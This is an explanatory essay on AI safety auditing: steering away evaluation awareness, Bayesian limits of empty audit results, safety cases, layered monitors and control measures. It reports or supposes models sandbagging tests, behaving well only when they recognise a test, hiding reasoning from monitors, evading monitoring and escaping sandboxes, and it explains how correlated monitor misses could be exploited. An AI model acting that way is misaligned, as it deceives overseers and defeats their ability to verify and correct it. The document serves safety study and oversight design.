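Strong steering can put a model into a state it never enters by itself. Steering subtracts the same amount at every token, whether or not the concept is active there. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, 83 per cent of the model's turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness, either in its text or in descriptions of its activations. The audits behind this figure differed slightly from those in the steering experiment, and the descriptions miss some cases of awareness. Even so, much of the steering probably acted on turns with little awareness to remove. On those turns, it may have moved the model past not thinking about a test and toward something like a firm conviction that everything is real.

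Researchers can check for this by comparing the altered activations with the range that occurs in ordinary text, and by testing changes of several strengths. An effect that appears with a small change and grows steadily is more convincing than one that appears only when the change is almost strong enough to garble the output. They can also remove a pattern only where it is present, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the Jacobian lens.

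Another option is patching, which copies activations from one real run into another. If researchers copy only one direction, however, the result can still be unnatural. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explained how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), and a layer with three numbers is enough to show it:

- a is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses it.
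- b is always 0.
- c is also 1 or −1, depending on the concept, and the model does use it.

The output is c + 2b, so it is −1 when the concept is absent. A researcher who has not noticed c patches the direction in which a and b rise together, copying its value from a run with the concept into a run without it. This moves a from −1 to 0 and b from 0 to 1, so the output changes from −1 to 1, the value it has when the concept is present. The researcher would conclude that the model uses this direction. But a affects nothing, and the patch changed the output only through b, which never varies in ordinary runs.

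Makelov and colleagues found real cases in GPT-2 small, including in a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even sensible explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. A simple check is to patch the parts of a direction separately. In the example, copying either a or b alone changes nothing. Given the reply, such a result is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove the explanation wrong.

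### When nothing changes

If steering has no effect on behaviour, the factor may play no part in it, but the researcher may also have chosen the wrong direction. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, several directions reduced talk of tests but produced no misaligned actions. A researcher who had tried only one of those would have concluded that awareness of being tested made no difference. The layer may also be wrong, the steering may be too weak, the model may store the concept in a second place, or the outcome may already be at its maximum or minimum.

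When researchers try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, a drop in how often it mentions tests does not prove that they succeeded. Thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it voice its suspicions less but had little effect on its unvoiced awareness. A model that stopped mentioning tests but still recognised them would go on behaving well, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising them. A second instrument, such as a natural language autoencoder, can show whether the awareness itself has decreased.

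The best safeguard is a positive control, meaning a model trained to behave differently when it recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained several such models. If suppressing test awareness makes one of them behave as it does outside tests, the chosen direction, layer and strength can detect at least that kind of dependence on test awareness. If it doesn't, a lack of change in the model under audit is almost no evidence that its behaviour is independent of test awareness.

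## From an empty result to a safety argument

After an audit finds nothing, someone still has to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. That decision depends on how much the empty result should lower their estimate of the risk, which they can calculate if they know the audit's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

### What one empty result is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour. An audit with a sensitivity of 30 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 30 of the 100 and misses 70. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless models and clears the other 855. Of the 925 models with an empty result, 70 have the behaviour, so an empty result lowers the chance that a model has it only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent. With a sensitivity of 95 per cent and the same false alarm rate, the audit would miss only 5 models, and the chance after an empty result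 would fall to 5 in 860, or about 0.6 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the counting:

odds after an empty result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate)

A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. The fraction is 0.74 for the weaker audit and 0.05 for the stronger one. The table shows the chance that remains after an empty result, for three starting points.

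| Sensitivity | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 42% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |

Nobody knows what share of advanced models have hidden goals, so the starting figure is a judgement, and reasonable people can disagree about it widely. An auditor can leave that disagreement open by publishing the fraction and letting each reader apply it to their own starting figure.

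The sensitivity is uncertain too. Auditors who caught ten planted behaviours out of ten can say with 95 per cent confidence only that their sensitivity is at least 74 per cent. At 74 per cent, an empty result lowers a 10 per cent risk to about 3 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent, and to support that figure auditors would have to catch about 350 planted cases without a miss. The AI agent that searched for the hidden goal in Claude Haiku 3.5 found it at most 15 per cent of the time, so an empty report from it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

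### From one audit to ten million runs

A model may misbehave only occasionally, so the overseer wants to know how often. If each run has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that all n runs go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 3/n. If nothing goes wrong in 3,000 runs, the overseer can therefore conclude, at that confidence level, that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

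This assumes that the monitor catches every event. If it catches only 30 per cent, the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.33 per cent. Even a limit of 0.1 per cent is weak for a popular service, because at ten million runs a day it allows up to 10,000 events daily. To show that events happen less than once a day, the developer would need 30 million clean runs, or 100 million with the weaker monitor. That is three to ten days of the service's own traffic. A developer who can't run that many tests could collect the evidence only by releasing the model and watching it, and by then any events would be affecting customers.

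The formula also treats the test runs as a random sample of real ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks this assumption. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 runs. Only the other 300 provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit rises to 1 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the runs can't establish an upper limit, however many the developer adds. The developer usually doesn't know how many of the runs the model recognised, since models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

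Tests can also be unrepresentative even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. Long tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance is 0.01 per cent at each step, the model will do something unwanted in about one in 1,000 runs of a ten-step test, but in 39 per cent of runs of a 5,000-step task.

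### What aviation engineers found about rare failures

Engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Designers of critical aircraft systems commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate for software. By the formula above, establishing it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

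Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A year without failures is therefore modest evidence that the program will get through the next year, and almost no evidence that it will run for a century without failing.

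AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a test of 30 million short runs is expensive but possible. However, companies now release new versions every few months, and each one needs its own record unless the developer can show that it is similar, in the ways that matter, to an older version with a clean record.

When testing cannot establish a low enough rate, any further confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works. For a conventional program, that confidence might come from a simple design or a mathematical proof about the code. For a neural network, it would have to come from interpretability or from safeguards outside the model.

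### The parts of a safety case

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and the paper argues that AI developers should learn from their experience. One of its examples is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

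At the top of a safety case is a claim, such as "this coding agent is acceptably safe to use inside the company". Narrower claims support it, and each of those needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports the claim. For example:

- Claim: the agent will not sabotage the company's code.
- Evidence: it completed 3,000 test tasks without sabotage.
- Reason: it behaves on real tasks as it does on tests.

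If the agent's internal state can't be verified, the last line is open to an objection. The 3,000 results may be accurate, but they don't support the claim if the agent recognised the tests. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater. A developer can answer it with evidence about the internal state, such as a steering experiment, or change the argument so that it no longer depends on whether the agent recognises the tests.

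A safety case also has to state what it covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then specify its operating conditions. They usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave deliberate attacks aside. Long argues that applying this approach to a highly capable AI system quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. The July intrusion illustrates two of them. OpenAI's agents did not stay within the boundary their designers had in mind, and if a model might work against its overseers, the possible attacker is part of the system.

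How much an argument depends on the internal state varies with its type. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four types, and each has its own weak point:

| Type of argument | What the developer claims | How a hidden internal state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause a catastrophe | It held back in the capability tests |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it even if it tried | It can mount stronger attacks than the ones in the safeguard tests |
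| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but won't | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The adviser has a hidden state of its own |

Inability and control arguments are easier to defend because they don't depend on the model's motives. To check an inability argument, the developer can train the model on correct solutions and test it again. In the UK game, this training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. To check a control argument, a red team makes the model attack the safeguards as hard as it can. A trustworthiness argument depends entirely on the model's motives, so it relies much more on an empty audit result.

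The easier arguments stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could argue in 2024 that their systems were incapable of serious harm, but that systems with much more dangerous capabilities would need an argument about safeguards or about what the system is inclined to do. This change has already happened in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra may have critical cyber capabilities. The company could therefore no longer rely on the model being too weak to do serious damage.

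Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) adds another kind of inability argument for models that might hide their aims and abilities. A developer could argue that the model lacks the skills to deceive its overseers consistently, even if it has skills that would be dangerous if someone else used them. This argument, too, works only until models gain the skills to deceive. In a safety-case exercise from the same period, Anthropic imagined a future model whose developers could not rule out that it might be able to sandbag tests and undermine monitoring. OpenAI has since reported that Astra showed both abilities when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

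The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a safety case could use interpretability either to detect misalignment, with a red team or other evidence to support the detector's accuracy, or to remove misalignment from the model. The first use is easier to check, because if a developer keeps changing a model until the detector finds nothing, an empty result is guaranteed, and someone needs a different detector to find out whether the misalignment is gone. AISI also cautions that even in a carefully structured safety case, the most important details will depend on scientific debate about experiments.

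### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes three claims that correspond closely to the terms of Bayes' rule.

The first consideration is how likely misalignment seemed before any audit. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. If people struggle to produce such a model on purpose, one is less likely to appear by accident. This is reasonable, though a full training run applies far more pressure to a model than most research projects can.

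The second claim is the empty result. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no dangerous coherent goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Anthropic also argues that there was little risk from contamination or Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The safety argument depends on this, because if training penalises every lie that a probe catches, the lies that survive will mostly be those it misses. The probe's sensitivity, measured on lies from before the training, would then be much too high an estimate for the lies that remain.

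The third claim is that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment. Anthropic's reasons include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and it also discusses evaluation awareness and the realism of its tests. In terms of Bayes' rule, this claim supports the audit's sensitivity. It is also the claim most likely to stop being true, because it relies partly on a weakness that developers are trying to remove.

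Anthropic bases its safety argument for Claude Opus 5 on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties, so Anthropic sees no reason to rate its risk much differently. Such comparisons are common in engineering, and they let a developer avoid repeating the whole argument for each model.

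But a comparison carries over any error in the earlier assessment. If the audit of Fable 5 missed something because of a blind spot in its instruments, the same instruments would probably miss it in Opus 5. A series of comparisons can also hide gradual change. If each of ten successors to a model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, and the tests can't detect a difference that small, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Anthropic can guard against this by regularly comparing new models with a fixed standard as well as with the latest release.

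### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most safety cases concern the release of a finished model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI proposed starting earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning can continue. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

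Several of the guidelines address the problem of empty results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which they stop. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that the model has less reason to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. Developers should store transcripts in a form nobody can alter, and monitor agents live with a system with high recall (sensitivity). An alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

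The limit on test recognition is the most interesting of these because it makes a failure of the evidence a reason to stop, even if the model has done nothing wrong. But it works only if the developer can also measure recognition that the model does not write down.

The guidelines also include procedures for people to follow. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists worst-case stress tests, a record of dissenting views, an account of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He considers the list good but not sufficient for a safety case for a very advanced system. He would also let the board and members of the technical staff veto a run, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

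He also wants a foiled or abandoned attempt to count as a misalignment incident. By counting attempts, a developer can learn much more from the same number of runs, provided the monitor can recognise an attempt. Suppose only one attempt in 100 to escape a sandbox succeeds. Seeing no escapes in 3,000 runs would be unsurprising even if the model tried in one run out of 30. Seeing no attempts in those runs would put the rate of trying below 0.1 per cent, and the rate of escape below 0.001 per cent if the sandbox kept stopping 99 attempts in 100.

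By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and from there to public release. OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that study the internals of models, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will spend four months with a team of six on four claims:

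1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their overseers.
2. Strong tests and red teams do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did subvert its overseers, its reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims are empty results, and their value depends on the fourth. If Apollo finds that a monitor would detect the reasoning in only 30 per cent of cases, months of internal use without an alert are weak evidence that no attempts occurred. Apollo will publish which questions it could not assess, which is a good sign. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi points out that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

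AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) supports the focus on training. It says that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing advanced systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

### How much to expect from looking inside

If safety cases increasingly have to argue that a model is trustworthy, a reliable way to read its internal state would be extremely valuable. The best-known argument for pursuing one is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It compares judging a model by its behaviour to finding out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be useful, but a deceptive person can lie. A model's activations produce its behaviour, and training has put much less pressure on the model to disguise them than to disguise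 its behaviour.

Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He imagines developers using it as doctors do, first to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment, in this case training, is working. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

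There has been progress since then. By 2025, Anthropic had identified 30 million concepts in one of its models, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, so the inventory covered perhaps 3 per cent. Newer tools that turn activations into text don't need such an inventory, and they have revealed suspicions and plans that models did not write down. But their measured success at finding a hidden goal is still far from "most".

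Even if Anthropic met its goal, the remaining risk might be too high. If "most" meant 90 per cent and the scan had a 5 per cent false alarm rate, an empty result would lower a 10 per cent risk to about 1.2 per cent. That would be a great help to a developer choosing which of several training runs to continue, but it would not be enough by itself to justify releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe. Amodei wanted to use the scan together with other techniques, and thought it too undeveloped in 2025 for governments to require. Anthropic has since pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, which adds a check that does not depend on interpretability succeeding.

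Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in May 2025 he argued against that view in a personal capacity. He thought that people rightly distrust a model's behaviour but are often less sceptical of the tools for reading its internals. Concepts overlap, reconstructions leave errors, and nobody can be sure that a search has covered everything. He thought any attempt to be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system would face this problem.

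Nanda also thought critics underestimate what overseers can do without reading activations. Overseers can edit the chain of thought so that the model believes it has ruled out a test, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistent answers. He still considered interpretability worthwhile as one layer among several, particularly because it may catch cases that other methods miss. He acknowledged that his forecast was uncertain, since large numbers of AI systems doing research might one day make breakthroughs that people have not.

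In December 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind described a change of strategy that follows from this. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and toward specific safety problems on which they could measure progress. They start with the simplest method that might work and move to a more complicated one only if it works better. The steering experiments on evaluation awareness are a good example of this kind of research, because they answered a question that mattered for a release decision without a full account of how the model worked.

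The case for this pragmatic approach is that measuring progress on a limited task gives an overseer a sensitivity figure to use in a calculation, which an elegant explanation of part of a network does not. But the tasks with known answers may differ from the problems that matter, as planted behaviours probably differ from faults that develop during training. A method that succeeds on such a task could fail on a model that has learned to deceive in a way nobody thought to test. More basic research might reduce that risk, so it would be a mistake for the whole field to follow one strategy.

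### Layers with the same blind spot

Combining several imperfect instruments helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor and a probe each miss 30 per cent of real cases, and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, together they miss 30 per cent of 30 per cent, or 9 per cent. If they always miss the same cases, together they still miss 30 per cent.

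Instruments with nothing else in common can still miss the same cases, because some cases are harder for all of them. Suppose two instruments each miss 10 per cent of easy cases and 50 per cent of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each misses 30 per cent overall, so if their misses were fully independent, both would miss 9 per cent of cases. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss 1 per cent of the easy cases and 25 per cent of the hard ones, or 13 per cent overall. A model trying to avoid detection would make this worse by choosing the hard cases.

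Other causes of shared failure are easier to remove. Two probes trained on the same examples of lying will tend to miss the same new kinds of lies. An investigator and a monitor built on the same language model may make the same mistakes. An instrument that reads text and one that reads activations are more likely to fail independently, since a model can keep an intention out of its written reasoning while its activations still contain it.

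An overseer can measure how much two instruments' misses overlap by running both on the same planted cases. If the first misses 30 cases out of 100 and the second catches 21 of those 30, their misses look independent. If the second catches only 5, the overlap is large. The estimate is rough, because 21 out of 30 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. Butler and Finelli found a harder version of this problem in aviation. Engineers hoped that several separately written programs would rarely fail at once, but showing that they failed independently at very low rates would have taken an infeasible amount of testing.

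The order in which the instruments operate matters as well. Help Net Security describes OpenAI's expanded monitoring system, in which classifiers check the activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, a real case has to get past both stages before anyone receives an alert. For two instruments that each miss 30 per cent of cases, the results are very different:

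| Arrangement | Cases missed if misses are independent | Cases missed if misses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Either instrument can raise the alarm | 9% | 30% |
| The second checks only what the first flags | 51% | 30% |

The second arrangement reduces false alarms. If each instrument has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and the errors are independent, the first arrangement flags 9.75 per cent of harmless cases and the second only 0.25 per cent. The second also saves computation, because the investigators, which need more of it, examine only a small share of the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. For such an arrangement to work, the first stage should be very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms. If the classifiers caught 95 per cent of cases and flagged 20 per cent of harmless activity, the two stages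 together would catch about 67 per cent of cases, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

A safety case therefore needs more than a claim of "defence in depth". The developer should report how many planted cases got past the whole system and whether the layers work side by side or one after another.

### Giving the system less power

An overseer can limit the damage from a hidden fault even when they can't make the fault less likely. Suppose a company expects that a hidden fault in an AI agent would cost it 50 times what it gains from using the agent. Using the agent makes financial sense only if the chance of a fault is below 2 per cent. After an empty result, that chance is 0.6 per cent if the audit has 95 per cent sensitivity, which is low enough, but 7.6 per cent if the audit has 30 per cent sensitivity, which is too high. If the company blocks large payments so that the worst loss is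 ten times the gain, the limit rises to 10 per cent and even the weaker audit is enough.

Researchers in AI control take this approach. They design safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them, and some assume that neither the model's reasoning nor its internals will be readable. OpenAI does something similar in training. Because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, it trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways out.

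Restrictions are also hard to verify. A red team that finds no way out of a sandbox has produced another empty result, because a later model may find an exit the team missed. Restrictions become harder to keep once a model is a product, since people want agents that can use their files, accounts and the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment becomes more important as models gain broader access. A developer can therefore postpone the question of a model's goals by limiting its power, but has to return to it when customers want the model to do more.

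On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it and give up human control. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because a developer who could not verify a system would have to stop even without evidence of a problem.

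OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor the model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires.

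Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that waiting for a threshold is a mistake. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before the company tried to deploy it. His most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

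As a stopgap, Westover proposes rules that don't require judging a model's internal state. One would ban companies from using any AI model for AI research until six months after they made it, and another would limit the computing power they use for that research. Such rules are much easier to check than a safety case, but they would slow safe and dangerous research alike. In discussing pauses based on safety cases, Westover accepts that a pause can last too long, delaying benefits or letting an adversary build powerful AI first. He believes that the United States is several months ahead of China and has time to slow down.

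His main objection is weaker against a threshold for monitoring than against a general claim of safety, because testers can measure how many planted cases a monitor catches. But a model that can evade the monitor might hold back during the test and so look easier to monitor than it is. As with sandbagging, the developer can address this by training a copy of the model to evade the monitor and measuring how often it succeeds, so that the result depends less on whether the model holds back.
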